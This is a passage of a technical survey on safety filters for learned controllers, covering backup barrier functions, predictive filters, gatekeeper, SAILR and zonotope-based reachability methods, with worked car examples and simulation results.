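The function h is non-negative exactly when the backup works from x. In general h has no formula, so the filter computes it by simulating the backup. The car is an exception because, with full braking as the backup, h is the stopping margin.

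The filter must also compute how the present action changes h. An action moves the state slightly, which shifts every later point on the backup path. While simulating the path, the filter therefore computes how far each later point would move per unit of change in the present state. Each point on the path then gives one inequality that is linear in the action, and a quadratic program finds the action closest to the network's that satisfies all of these inequalities.

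The program always has a solution as long as h is non-negative, because the backup's own action is one. That action moves the system along the path that the filter has just predicted, so the predicted points do not shift and their margins do not shrink. Every inequality therefore holds, and the backup can only choose actions that the actuators can deliver.

For the car at 11.5 m, with the barrier rate γ set to 5 per second, this filter would replace the proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² with gentle braking at 1.25 m/s². Shielding would brake the car four times as hard.

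How much freedom the filter leaves the policy depends on the backup controller. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and whose state consisted of its sideways position, speed and heading. With a backup that steered mildly and held a target speed, the recoverable set was clearly smaller than the viability kernel, which they approximated with Hamilton–Jacobi methods. With a backup that steered more aggressively and slowed the car to a stop, the two sets were almost identical. They were also almost identical for an aircraft avoiding another that held its course, with a backup that turned at the maximum rate.

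For the three-variable car, each decision took 1.4 ms to simulate the backup and 3.6 ms to solve the program. For a drone with 16 state variables, these steps took 4.9 ms and 28.3 ms. Solving the program takes most of the time because every sampled point on the path adds a constraint. The Hamilton–Jacobi computation was infeasible for the drone.

A filter of this kind checks only a finite number of points on the path, so it needs a small margin to cover the gaps between them. It also relies on the simulation more than shielding does, because it uses the path's sensitivities as well as the path itself. Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-robust backup control barrier functions*, point out that unmodelled disturbances make the true backup path impossible to compute directly, so the standard method no longer guarantees safety. Their version adds bounds on how far the disturbed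 path can stray from the predicted one.

### Searching for a backup at every step

A fixed backup may be the wrong one for the situation, as braking is when only a swerve would avoid the wall. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, drop the fixed backup and let an optimiser look for a suitable one at each step. Their *predictive safety filter* takes the network's action a and solves

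minimise ‖a − u₀‖ over all action sequences u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

subject to three conditions: the model predicts each state from the one before, every state and action stays within its limits, and the last state lies in the terminal set. If some valid sequence begins with a, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves a alone. Otherwise, it applies the first action of the closest valid sequence. For the car at 11.5 m, that is an acceleration of about 2.4 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop.

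Sometimes the solver finds no valid sequence of N steps, even though it found one at the previous step. The filter then searches for a sequence of N − 1 steps. If the model is accurate, the rest of the previous plan is a valid one. If the failures continue, the horizon keeps shrinking until the system reaches the terminal set, where a simple controller with a known guarantee takes over. Failing to find a valid plan that exists therefore reduces performance but not safety, provided the filter has kept the old plan.

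The disadvantage is that the filter must solve an optimisation problem, in general a nonlinear one, before every action. Bastani raised this objection to earlier filters of the same type, which had mostly been limited to linear systems, and gave it as a reason to simulate a ready-made policy instead. Simulating one path takes less computation and is more predictable than searching over thousands, but the search can find a backup manoeuvre that no one thought to program.

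Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for a model learned from data, which will be somewhat wrong. The filter still plans with its best estimate of the dynamics, but it tightens the limits along the plan. If each limit is scaled to equal 1, the planned state at step i must stay below 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

Here ε sets the size of the tightening, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could return the system to its plan after an error. The tightening grows along the plan because errors accumulate. Another constraint keeps plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain, so the learner can enter new regions only gradually, as data from their borders improve the model.

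For any choice of ε, the system is guaranteed to stay inside its limits at all times with the chosen probability, provided that a valid plan exists at the start and the model error is small enough.

The test used one simulated pendulum, which had to swing from hanging to upright without passing 185°, 5° beyond the target. The terminal set contained slow swings within 30° of hanging. Before each action, the filter had to find a plan of at most 20 steps that would return the pendulum to this set. The learner succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of experience, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

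The test used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which tighten the limits by 38 per cent at the end of a 20-step plan. The theorem shows that a suitable error bound exists but does not give its value. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore chose ε and ρ by running random simulations, so the guarantee in the experiment is partly empirical.

Small departures from the model can also leave the filter's optimisation problem without a solution. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second problem that permits but penalises constraint violations, so it always has a solution. Applying its solutions steers the system back to states where the original problem can be solved.

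### Choosing when to switch

Shielding checks a single plan, in which the network acts for one step and then the backup takes over, so it can trigger the backup unnecessarily. Suppose the backup is to pull onto the hard shoulder and stop, and a lorry is parked on the shoulder ahead. The shield lets the car drive on until the last moment it can still stop behind the lorry, then makes it pull over, even though the lane is clear and the shoulder is free again just beyond the lorry.

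*Gatekeeper*, a filter developed at the University of Michigan, chooses when to switch from the nominal policy to the backup. Each candidate plan follows the nominal policy for a time T_S and then the backup. The filter simulates candidates with different values of T_S, starting with the longest allowed, and commits to the first one that breaks no rule and ends in the terminal set. In the example of the car and the lorry, it would find that the car can safely drive on for four seconds and then pull over, so the car would carry on.

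The safety argument is again an induction. The filter commits to a new plan when it finds a valid one and otherwise continues with the old one, so the system always has a committed plan that is safe to the end. The filter needs to check only a finite stretch of each plan, because the backup keeps the system in the terminal set after that.

A backup manoeuvre does not have to end at rest. A helicopter mapping the edge of a wildfire cannot wait in one spot, because the fire spreads. If it can fly faster than the fire's top speed, flying directly away from the flames works as a backup, and the terminal set moves outwards with the fire.

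Following the nominal trajectory for as long as possible before switching to the backup may not be best for every task. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) lets the designer choose the switching time using any cost function. It also derives a bound on the performance lost by using an easily computed backup instead of the best one, and the system can calculate this bound during operation.

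In the example of the car and the wall, gatekeeper has no advantage, because driving towards the wall never makes it easier to stop later. It helps when a backup manoeuvre that would fail if started now will work if started later.

### Comparing the backup filters

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues wrote shielding, gatekeeper and backup barrier functions in one notation and compared them by the set of states in which each filter leaves the nominal action unchanged. They proved that, given the same backup, model and terminal set, gatekeeper leaves the nominal action unchanged in every state where shielding does. If shielding accepts the nominal action, then the plan that switches to the backup after one step is valid. Gatekeeper's search includes that plan, so it finds at least one valid plan.

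The relation to backup barrier functions is less direct, because these never check a plan that starts with the nominal policy. Suppose the barrier filter is inactive at a state and at all recoverable states nearby. For a short time, the filtered and unfiltered systems then follow the same path. The barrier filter keeps this path inside the recoverable set, so the backup still works from a point slightly further along, and gatekeeper has a valid plan. The argument can fail at states on the edge of the inactive region, where the barrier filter might have to act as soon as the system moves on.

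These theorems compare the filters in one state at a time. They do not show that gatekeeper will intervene less over a whole journey, because once two filters act differently, the system follows different paths. The second theorem also guarantees only that some positive switching time exists, which could be shorter than the interval between the times that a practical version tests.

Kim and colleagues then ran the filters in two simulated tasks. In the first, a reach-avoid task, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy took the robot into a side pocket where it could hide. In the second, a car modelled with eight state variables drove along a five-lane road at 10 m/s. Its own lane was clear, the next lane held a moving vehicle, and the backup was to change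 to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

| Test | Filter | Nominal action kept | Goal reached | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms, or 1.30 ms in parallel |
| Highway | backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
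| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms, or 2.97 ms in parallel |

In the hallway, shielding and the barrier filter sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. Gatekeeper also sent it to the pocket the first time the obstacle passed, but then found a plan that followed the nominal policy long enough for the robot to reach the goal. On the highway, shielding and the barrier filter made the car change lanes unnecessarily, while under gatekeeper it drove straight on.

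Gatekeeper can search quickly because its candidate plans are independent, so a computer can simulate them all at once. In the hallway, this made gatekeeper as fast as shielding. All the filters finished well within the time between decisions (100 ms in the hallway and 50 ms on the highway), although the barrier filter used more than half of that time on the highway.

The percentages are averages over only five trials per test, with random starting conditions. The nominal policies were conventional controllers, not neural networks. Dimitra Panagou co-wrote the paper and also helped to develop gatekeeper, and both tests are situations in which choosing the switching time should help. The tests show clearly what can go wrong with an early switch, but they are weak evidence of how often it goes wrong in ordinary driving.

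### Why judging safety by the backup makes a filter cautious

Kim and colleagues call the underlying problem "safety evaluation on backup". The filter is meant to determine whether the system will stay safe, but it tests only whether a particular emergency manoeuvre would succeed. It does not check whether the network itself would have driven past the lorry safely.

Some of this caution comes from the timing of the switch to the backup manoeuvre, which gatekeeper addresses. Its advantage depends on how far ahead it searches and how finely it divides that time. With a short horizon or a coarse grid, it behaves almost like shielding, while a longer or finer search takes more computation.

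The remaining caution comes from the backup manoeuvre itself, and no choice of switching time removes it. The predictive safety filter is less affected because it can plan a swerve where a fixed backup would only brake. Its plan must still reach the terminal set within N steps, so a short horizon or a small terminal set also makes it cautious.

Some of shielding's caution is justified. The states that gatekeeper accepts and shielding rejects are exactly those from which the backup would fail if it took over after one step. While the car is passing the lorry, it has no shoulder to pull onto, so its safety depends on a correct forecast of the traffic and the network's own actions for several seconds. Shielding ensures that a backup manoeuvre that could start almost immediately is always available. This extra protection is mostly unnecessary when the forecast is reliable, but it could justify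 a large loss of performance when other drivers are unpredictable. Kim and colleagues' tests do not measure this benefit, because their filters could simulate the obstacles' motion.

### Backups chosen or judged by learning

A poor backup makes the filter cautious, which is a reason to learn a better one. Learning can preserve a hard guarantee as long as the filter still tests each recovery on an accurate model. The Reinforcement Learning Backup Shield does this by adding a backup trained with reinforcement learning to hand-designed ones of the kind used in backup control barrier functions. A state counts as recoverable if any of the backups can bring the system safely to the terminal set. The learned backup can therefore enlarge the set of recoverable states but cannot shrink it, even if it is badly trained.

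A safety filter loses its hard guarantee when its judgement of whether an action is safe is also learned. Recovery RL, published by Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues in 2021, has no model for simulating a backup manoeuvre, so it trains a network to estimate the probability of a future violation, at first from recorded examples of violations and then from the robot's own experience. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a fixed threshold, a learned recovery policy takes over. This is useful for a robot that handles objects too difficult to model, but there is no other check to catch the mistake if the network underestimates a risk.

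Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, object to the fixed threshold on other grounds. In some states, the backup is likely to fail whatever the learner does next. A fixed threshold then blocks every action, although the backup offers no protection. Their method, SAILR, compares the proposed action with the backup's. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of failure if the system takes action a in state s and follows the backup from then on, with later failures discounted by γ per step. The filter intervenes if

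Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

for a small threshold η. The difference on the left is the action's *advantage*, which here measures extra danger. Suppose η is 0.01. If the backup would fail with probability 0.02 and the proposed action raises this to 0.05, the filter steps in. If the probability is 0.9 either way, it does not, and the learner is free to try something that might work better.

The rule leads to a bound on failure. Imagine replacing the backup's actions with the learner's, one step at a time. Each replacement that the filter allows adds at most η to the probability of failure, and the discounted number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Wagener and colleagues prove that, from the starting state,

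discounted probability of failure ≤ Q(start, backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)

The term σ allows for errors in Q. It is zero if the estimates are exact or consistently pessimistic, and grows as they become too optimistic. With σ and η both zero, the filtered learner is at least as safe as the backup. The backup has to be safe only from the start of a run, not from every state the learner might reach.

Dividing by 1 − γ makes the bound much weaker. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, it multiplies σ + η by 100. A threshold of 0.01 then adds 1 to the bound, making it uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. To add no more than one percentage point, σ + η must be at most 0.0001, and an estimate learned from data will rarely be that accurate. Even a tight bound limits the probability of failure without ruling failure out.

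SAILR is also designed to make the filter unnecessary after training. Whenever the filter intervenes, the learner's episode ends with a penalty of −1, as if it had failed, while the backup brings the real system to safety. In every state at least one action passes the check, so the best policy for this altered task never triggers an intervention. If training finds a policy whose score is within ε of the best, running it without the filter raises the bound on failure by only ε.

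The drawback is that the learner can never benefit from an action the filter forbids. Let P be the discounted probability that the best possible policy would trigger an intervention. Wagener and colleagues show that, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the best by at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If P is 0.1, the learner may lose up to 20 of those points, however long it trains. A better backup, or a more accurate estimate of its risks, can reduce this loss by letting the filter allow more of the best policy's actions.

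## Checking a whole planned trajectory with forward reachable sets

A filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre usually predicts a single path, but a real car or drone never follows it exactly, because brakes vary, wind gusts push the vehicle sideways and motors respond late. Filters based on reachability therefore compute a *forward reachable set*, which contains every state the system could occupy over a period, given its plan and stated limits on the errors. If the set touches no obstacle, the vehicle will not collide during that period as long as the errors stay within those limits.

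Suppose the car is travelling towards the wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by somewhere between 4.5 and 5 m/s². From 12 m away, the shield with an exact model accepted one step of acceleration at 3 m/s², because the car would then stop after 11.62 m. If the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², the car would travel 1.015 m during the step and another 10.3²/9, or 11.79 m, while braking, for a total of 12.80 m. The possible stopping points therefore range from 11.62 m to 12.80 m. A reachability filter rejects the plan because the wall, at 12 m, is within that range. It would also reject one more step at constant speed, because the car could then need 12.11 m in total to stop.

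For most nonlinear systems no one can compute the exact reachable set, so filters compute an *over-approximation*, a set that is certain to contain the true one and is usually larger. If this set overlaps an obstacle, the filter rejects the plan, even though a collision may not be possible. A loose approximation therefore leads the filter to reject more safe plans, which reduces performance but not safety. The computed sets also cover whole intervals of time, so the filter detects a possible collision with a thin post that it could miss by checking only the positions at decision times.

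### Zonotopes and slicing

Most of these filters store sets as zonotopes. A *zonotope* has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, …, gₘ, its *generators*. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ

for which each coefficient β lies between −1 and 1. In a plane, two generators at right angles give a rectangle, and two at another angle give a parallelogram. Each generator in a new direction adds another pair of parallel sides.

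Computers can handle these sets quickly. They apply a linear map to a zonotope by applying it to the centre and to each generator. They add two zonotopes by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators, which gives the set of all sums of a point from one zonotope and a point from the other.

For example, suppose a car can follow any plan with a constant speed k between 4 and 6 m/s. After 2 s it has travelled 2k metres. The possible pairs of distance and speed form a zonotope with centre (10, 5) and one generator, (2, 1). The slowest plan, (8, 4), corresponds to β = −1, and the fastest, (12, 6), to β = 1.

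The car may also be up to 0.5 m ahead of or behind its plan. The possible errors form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generator (0.5, 0). Adding this to the plan's zonotope gives a parallelogram with centre (10, 5) and generators (2, 1) and (0.5, 0), which contains every combination of plan and error.

If an obstacle lies between 11.2 m and 12.2 m, a filter that tested the whole set of positions the car could reach under all plans, from 7.5 m to 12.5 m, would reject every plan. But the policy proposes one particular speed. *Slicing* fixes the first generator's coefficient to match that speed and leaves the error's coefficient free. For 5.5 m/s, the fixed coefficient is (5.5 − 5)/1 = 0.5, so the slice is centred on 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 m and runs from 10.5 m to 11.5 m. It overlaps the obstacle, so the filter rejects 5.5 m/s. The slice for 5 m/s runs from 9.5 m to 10.5 m and is clear of the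 obstacle.

The filter can get the same answer by widening the obstacle instead of the car's position. With 0.5 m added at each end, the obstacle runs from 10.7 m to 12.7 m, and the filter only needs to check whether the point 2k lies inside it. Every speed below 5.35 m/s passes. The widened obstacle is the same for every plan, so the filter can compute it once and then test many plans with a few multiplications each.

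### A policy that chooses plans

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses slicing as the central step of a safety filter for reinforcement learning. The policy chooses the parameters of a short plan rather than steering angles or motor thrusts, and a conventional controller then follows the plan. For a simulated car, the parameters are a speed to reach after 2 s and a sideways position to reach after 4 s. For a simulated drone, they are the velocities to reach in each of three directions after 1.5 s.

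Every plan ends in a stop, after 6 s for the car and 3 s for the drone, so each plan contains its own backup manoeuvre. The robots rarely reach the stop, because the car receives a new plan every 2 s and the drone every 1 s.

Most of the computation happens before the robot moves, and one collection of zonotopes covers all the plans. Shao and colleagues divide the car's 6 s into 120 intervals. For each interval, a software toolbox computes a zonotope of positions and plan parameters together, like the pairs of distance and speed above. The toolbox treats the parameters as extra state variables that stay constant during a plan, which later allows the filter to slice the set at the parameters the policy chooses.

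Another collection covers the tracking error. For each interval, it contains all the space that the robot's body could occupy relative to its planned position. Standard reachability software gave error bounds too loose to be useful, so the researchers used sampling instead, simulating a detailed model of the robot from the extreme combinations of starting state and plan parameters and finding the smallest box containing the results. To keep the boxes tight, they divided the car's possible starting states into 130 regions. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The researchers prove that extreme combinations produce the largest error for a simplified one-dimensional robot, but only assume that this holds for the full car and drone.

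### Replacing an unsafe plan

While the robot follows its current plan, the filter prepares the next one.

1. It predicts the robot's state at the moment when the new plan will begin, and selects the zonotopes computed for that kind of state.
2. For each time interval, it adds the tracking-error zonotope to the planning zonotope and slices the sum at the policy's parameters.
3. If the slices miss every obstacle, it accepts the policy's plan.
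4. If not, it samples other plan parameters, sorts them by distance from the policy's choice and takes the first that passes the test.
5. If none of the samples passes, the robot continues its previous plan, which ends in a stop.

The safety theorem has one explicit condition. For every starting state, every plan and every time t, it requires

space occupied by the robot at t ⊆ planned position at t + tracking-error zonotope

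If this holds, another induction proves that the robot never collides. The robot starts at rest, and its first plan is to stay still. After that, it follows either a new plan that the filter has found clear up to its final stop, or the rest of an earlier plan that passed the same test.

The theorem also assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses every obstacle within a fixed distance. Shao and colleagues note that the method could include moving obstacles if another system predicted their motion. The theorem does not guarantee progress, because a robot that finds no acceptable new plan will stop and may stay stopped.

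The decision-maker does not have to be a neural network. In the code that Shao and colleagues published, a person can drive the simulated car with the arrow keys, and the filter edits the commands so that the car never crashes.

### What happened in simulation

The car had to drive 500 m along a road with scattered obstacles, and the drone had to fly through a 100 m tunnel with randomly placed boxes. For each robot, Shao and colleagues trained one policy with the filter, one with a version of the filter restricted to a limited list of plans, and one with no filter.

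They also tested Reachability-based Trajectory Design, the earlier method that RTS extends. It uses the same kind of sets, but an optimiser chooses each plan by minimising a cost function over the next few seconds. In the "reward" version, the optimiser used the same reward as the learned policies. In the "standard" version, it planned towards waypoints from a route planner that the researchers had tuned by hand. The table shows the results of 500 tests of each method.

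| Robot | Method | Reached goal | Stopped safely | Collided | Decisions changed by the filter | Mean planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | RTS | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.058 s |
| Car | RTS, limited list of plans | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.057 s |
| Car | No filter | 82.4% | 0.0% | 17.6% | – | under 0.001 s |
| Car | Trajectory Design, reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | – | 0.20 s |
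| Car | Trajectory Design, standard | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% | – | 0.17 s |
| Drone | RTS | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.22 s |
| Drone | RTS, limited list of plans | 71.8% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 80.3% | 0.18 s |
| Drone | No filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | – | under 0.001 s |
| Drone | Trajectory Design, reward | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.0% | – | 0.86 s |
| Drone | Trajectory Design, standard | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0.0% | – | 0.22 s |

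The car's policy learned to slow down near obstacles and drive fast elsewhere, and the filter rarely had to change the policy's plans. With a limited list of plans, the car often got stuck, because its turning circle depends on its speed and the list gave it too little control over speed to get around some obstacles.

Reachability-based Trajectory Design never crashed either, but with the reward alone it stopped short of the goal in more than half the car tests. It plans only a few seconds ahead, whereas a learned policy can account for much later rewards. The difference was greatest in a third task, in which a cart on a short track had to swing a hanging pole upright. The filtered policy succeeded in 99.6 per cent of tests, while Reachability-based Trajectory Design always failed because it got stuck moving the cart back and forth. A hand-tuned route planner closes much of this gap for the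 car and drone, so one practical benefit of RTS is that training replaces this hand-tuning. Training took about 10 hours for the car and 2 hours for the drone on 16 parallel processes.

All the filtered planners met their deadlines. The car's planner used 0.058 s of the 2 s available, and the drone's used 0.22 s of 1 s. The car could have changed its plan far more often, but longer gaps between plans stopped the policy from switching lanes too frequently.

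### How much the drone owed to its filter

The filter changed 90.6 per cent of the drone's decisions. The policy still influenced the changed plans, because the filter looks for a safe plan close to the proposed one. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, later ran the same trained policy through 100 more tunnels. When RTS intervened, it altered the requested velocity by 1.22 m/s on average, about a quarter of the 5 m/s maximum. A change of that size would often leave the general direction intact.

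With no learned policy, the standard version of Reachability-based Trajectory Design got the drone to the goal in 76.2 per cent of tests, about seven percentage points fewer than RTS, and collected slightly more reward on average. This suggests that reachable sets and a sensible route account for most of the drone's success. A good way to isolate the learned policy's contribution would be to test a crude policy behind the same filter, such as one that always commands full speed towards the exit, but the comparison did not include such a test.

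The unfiltered drone is a poor baseline. Shao and colleagues explain that it learned to crash early because a longer flight accumulated more negative reward. Its 100 per cent collision rate therefore reflects failed training, and a competent unfiltered policy would presumably crash less often. The car gives a fairer comparison because its unfiltered policy learned the task and still crashed in more than a sixth of the tests.

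### Keeping the link between an action and its result

Kochdumper and colleagues object that RTS plans with a simplified model, and that random sampling often fails to find a safe action when actions have many components. Their filter uses the full nonlinear model. It computes the reachable set for all permitted actions at once, identifies which actions lead to an obstacle, and solves for the safe action closest to the one the policy chose.

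This requires a set that records which action leads to which states. An ordinary zonotope loses some of that information when the action has a nonlinear effect. Suppose an action α between −1 and 1 takes a robot to the position 10 + 2α + α² metres. A zonotope allows only linear terms, so it must replace α² with its range, 0 to 1. The position becomes 10.5 + 2α + 0.5β, where β can take any value between −1 and 1, whatever α is. If α = 0, the robot ends at 10 m, but the slice of the zonotope for that action runs from 10 m to 11 m.

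A *polynomial zonotope* allows powers and products of the coefficients, so it can store 10 + 2α + α² exactly. If there is a wall at 10.5 m, a filter using the polynomial set accepts any α below about 0.22, while one using the ordinary zonotope accepts only values below −0.25. The polynomial filter would therefore leave a proposed α of 0.2 unchanged, while the ordinary one would make the robot turn back.

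The polynomial sets also have independent coefficients for everything the filter cannot control, including disturbances, measurement errors and the approximation error of the set itself. The filter accepts an action only if it is safe for every value of these coefficients.

### Choosing a side of the obstacle

A drone heading straight for a box can pass to the left or right, but the average of those two actions would take it into the box. The safe actions can therefore form separate regions, and a safety layer's simple quadratic program cannot choose between them.

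Kochdumper and colleagues describe each obstacle by its flat faces. A point is outside the obstacle if it lies beyond at least one face. For every obstacle and time interval that could conflict, the filter gives each face a variable λ that must be 0 or 1, and solves

minimise ‖α − α₀‖² subject to: exactly one λ equals 1, and the robot stays beyond the face with that λ

where α₀ is the proposed action. This is a *mixed-integer program*, because some variables are whole numbers and others are continuous. Compared with sampling, it has the advantage of looking for the smallest correction directly.

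Such programs are NP-hard in general, which means that the worst cases can take impractically long to solve. The researchers use several shortcuts:

- They enclose the polynomial terms in ordinary zonotopes, which turns the problem into a linear or quadratic one with some whole-number variables.
- They merge the nearly identical constraints that arise when one obstacle conflicts with several consecutive time intervals.
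- They compute reachable sets in advance and extract the relevant part at run time.

All these shortcuts make the filter more cautious. The first loses some of the accuracy of polynomial zonotopes, but the filter can still test the policy's action against the accurate set and use the simplified program only if the action fails.

The reachability computation is another source of caution. It has to allow for the approximation error over all permitted actions, even though the robot will take only one. It also fixes the form of the control in advance, for example as one constant action followed by another. Shorter time steps, smaller sets and more changes of action all reduce this caution but require more computation.

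### Traffic, a tunnel and a small racing car

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, an unfiltered policy collided 10 times and reached its goal 1,907 times. With the filter, the same policy never collided and reached its goal 1,925 times. Solving the program took 43 ms on average. Merging constraints reduced this to 35 ms, but the policy then reached its goal one fewer time. The filter predicted other vehicles with a tool that computes every position they could reach while obeying the traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover drivers who break those rules.

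The filter checked only 0.8 s of driving at a time, and the basic method guarantees safety only until the end of that period. The car in the wall example, moving at 10 m/s, travels 8 m in 0.8 s, so a plan that starts 9 m from the wall would pass the check and leave the car 1 m from the wall at full speed. Kochdumper and colleagues propose ending every plan in a safe stop, as RTS does, or adding a separate planner that always has a safe manoeuvre ready.

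Filters can also avoid this problem by checking a single step against a controlled invariant set. Walter and colleagues require the zonotope of possible next states to lie entirely inside the set, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* does the same. Deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is computationally hard, so Walter and colleagues use a simpler linear test, which can reject a zonotope that fits but never accepts one that does not.

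The mixed-integer program was fastest for a drone flying in a vertical plane, where it took 4 ms. The safe actions formed a single convex region, so the program needed no whole-number variables. In the tunnel from the RTS experiments, both filters intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 decisions. The mean correction was 1.13 m/s with the new filter, 7 per cent smaller than the 1.22 m/s with RTS. Kochdumper and colleagues did not report whether this modest reduction helped the drone finish more often. They used RTS's simplified planning model for this test, so the result reflects their method of correction more than the benefit of a full model.

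Their hardware test used an F1TENTH, a 51 cm long autonomous racing car. They recorded the real car's motion and chose error bounds wide enough for the model to reproduce all of the recorded motion. A laser scanner located the obstacles. They had trained the policy in simulation, without a filter, on four maps similar to the test course. On the real course, the policy drove the car into an obstacle without the filter, but steered around it and reached the goal with the filter on.

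The car's own processor took 0.14 s on average to solve the program. The car's top speed in the test was 0.5 m/s, so it moved at most about 7 cm during an average computation. The demonstration shows that the method can run on a small onboard computer with real sensors. It consisted of individual drives on one course, so it does not provide a failure rate.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

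Researchers have since applied the same checks to policies that learn by imitating people. These policies often output a sequence of detailed movements, and replacing it with a simple plan described by a few parameters would lose the skill they had learned. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the policy's own movements. Its filter checks the space that a robot arm could sweep through during the next part of the sequence, then looks for a stopping manoeuvre that could follow it. If either check fails, the arm carries out the stopping manoeuvre it already has.

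With the filter, collision rates fell to zero, compared with between 5 and 35 per cent for the unfiltered policies. Some of the most successful policies performed worse because they had been completing tasks by breaking the constraints. A few weaker policies improved because the filter made them do the task differently. The guarantee assumes that the robot's state and the positions of the relevant objects are known.

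*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes a filter that slows a robot arm along its intended path instead of pushing it off that path. Their policies receive camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slower arm still produces observations like those in the training data. The filter compares the space the arm could occupy with the space a nearby person could reach, and each check takes 0.20 ms.

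On a real arm working close to people or a model face, the filtered policies completed 80 per cent of tasks on average and broke no safety limit. The unfiltered policies completed 79 per cent but were in an unsafe state 56 per cent of the time. When the arm sorted blocks beside a person, braking along the path succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 43 per cent for a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions. Each figure comes from 30 trials, and the comparison covered only one barrier function design.

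### Tighter bounds and faster checks

Wide error bounds make reachable sets large, so several newer methods try to narrow the bounds. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small drone through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air rebounding from the walls disturbed it. The filter classified an average of 25 per cent of the policy's actions in the canyon as safe when it used fixed worst-case bounds, and 63 per cent when it used bounds predicted from recent flight data.

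The predicted bounds extend three standard deviations on either side of the expected disturbance. They suit disturbances that follow a pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that the bounds do not cover a sudden push from a person.

*Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bounds the tracking error, which RTS estimates by sampling. It uses coordinates in which much of a flying vehicle's error behaves linearly, and encloses the remaining nonlinear effects with a proved bound. The resulting zonotopes contain every possible tracking error at every moment, provided that disturbances stay within their limits. In real quadrotor flights, they contained every measured error in the drone's orientation. However, the method computes these sets for one given trajectory, whereas RTS needs bounds for a whole range of plans before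 the policy chooses one.

Driving systems now combine these checks with other kinds of decision-maker. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes driving actions, and the system checks them in turn using reachability analysis until it finds a safe one. If none passes, a fail-safe manoeuvre is always available.

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes set-based checks as too slow for real-time use in complicated traffic and often too cautious. It proposes approximating the set operations with a neural network. This could make the checks much faster, but an approximate set may leave out a motion the car could make, so a hard guarantee would need a separate bound on the network's error.

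## Computing in advance every state from which safety can be kept

The filters described so far test particular plans, so they may override the policy even when an untested plan would have kept the system safe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* avoids this by computing in advance, for every state, whether some controller could keep the system safe from there. The states where this is possible form the viability kernel, so the filter can wait to override the policy until failure is about to become unavoidable.

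Suppose a post stands in the road instead of a wall. A car moving at 10 m/s must shift 1.5 m sideways to clear it, and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The swerve takes about 0.77 s, during which the car travels just under 8 m. The viability kernel therefore includes states about 8 m from the post, 2 m closer than braking alone would allow. The Hamilton–Jacobi computation finds these states because it covers every manoeuvre the model allows.

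### The value of a state

The computation starts from a margin ℓ(x), which is zero or more inside the constraint set and negative outside it. For the car and the wall, ℓ is the distance to the wall. The *value* of a state is the best worst-case margin over the future:

V(x) = the largest value, over all controllers, of the smallest ℓ along the path from x

If V(x) is zero or more, some controller never breaks a rule. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore make up the viability kernel.

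For the car, V is the stopping margin, because the car is closest to the wall when it stops. At 10 m/s, V is 2 m when the car is 12 m from the wall and −2 m when it is 8 m away.

In discrete time, the value satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The smallest margin over the future is the smaller of the margin now and the smallest margin from the next step onwards. For the car at 12 m, full braking leads to a state with a value of 2 m, and constant speed leads to one with a value of 1 m. The larger of these is 2 m, which is less than the present distance of 12 m, so V is 2 m.

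A computer can solve the equation by starting with V = ℓ everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass extends the prediction by one time step. The car's value starts at 12 m, falls to 4.5 m after ten passes and settles at 2 m after twenty, because the car takes twenty steps to stop.

### A game against the disturbance

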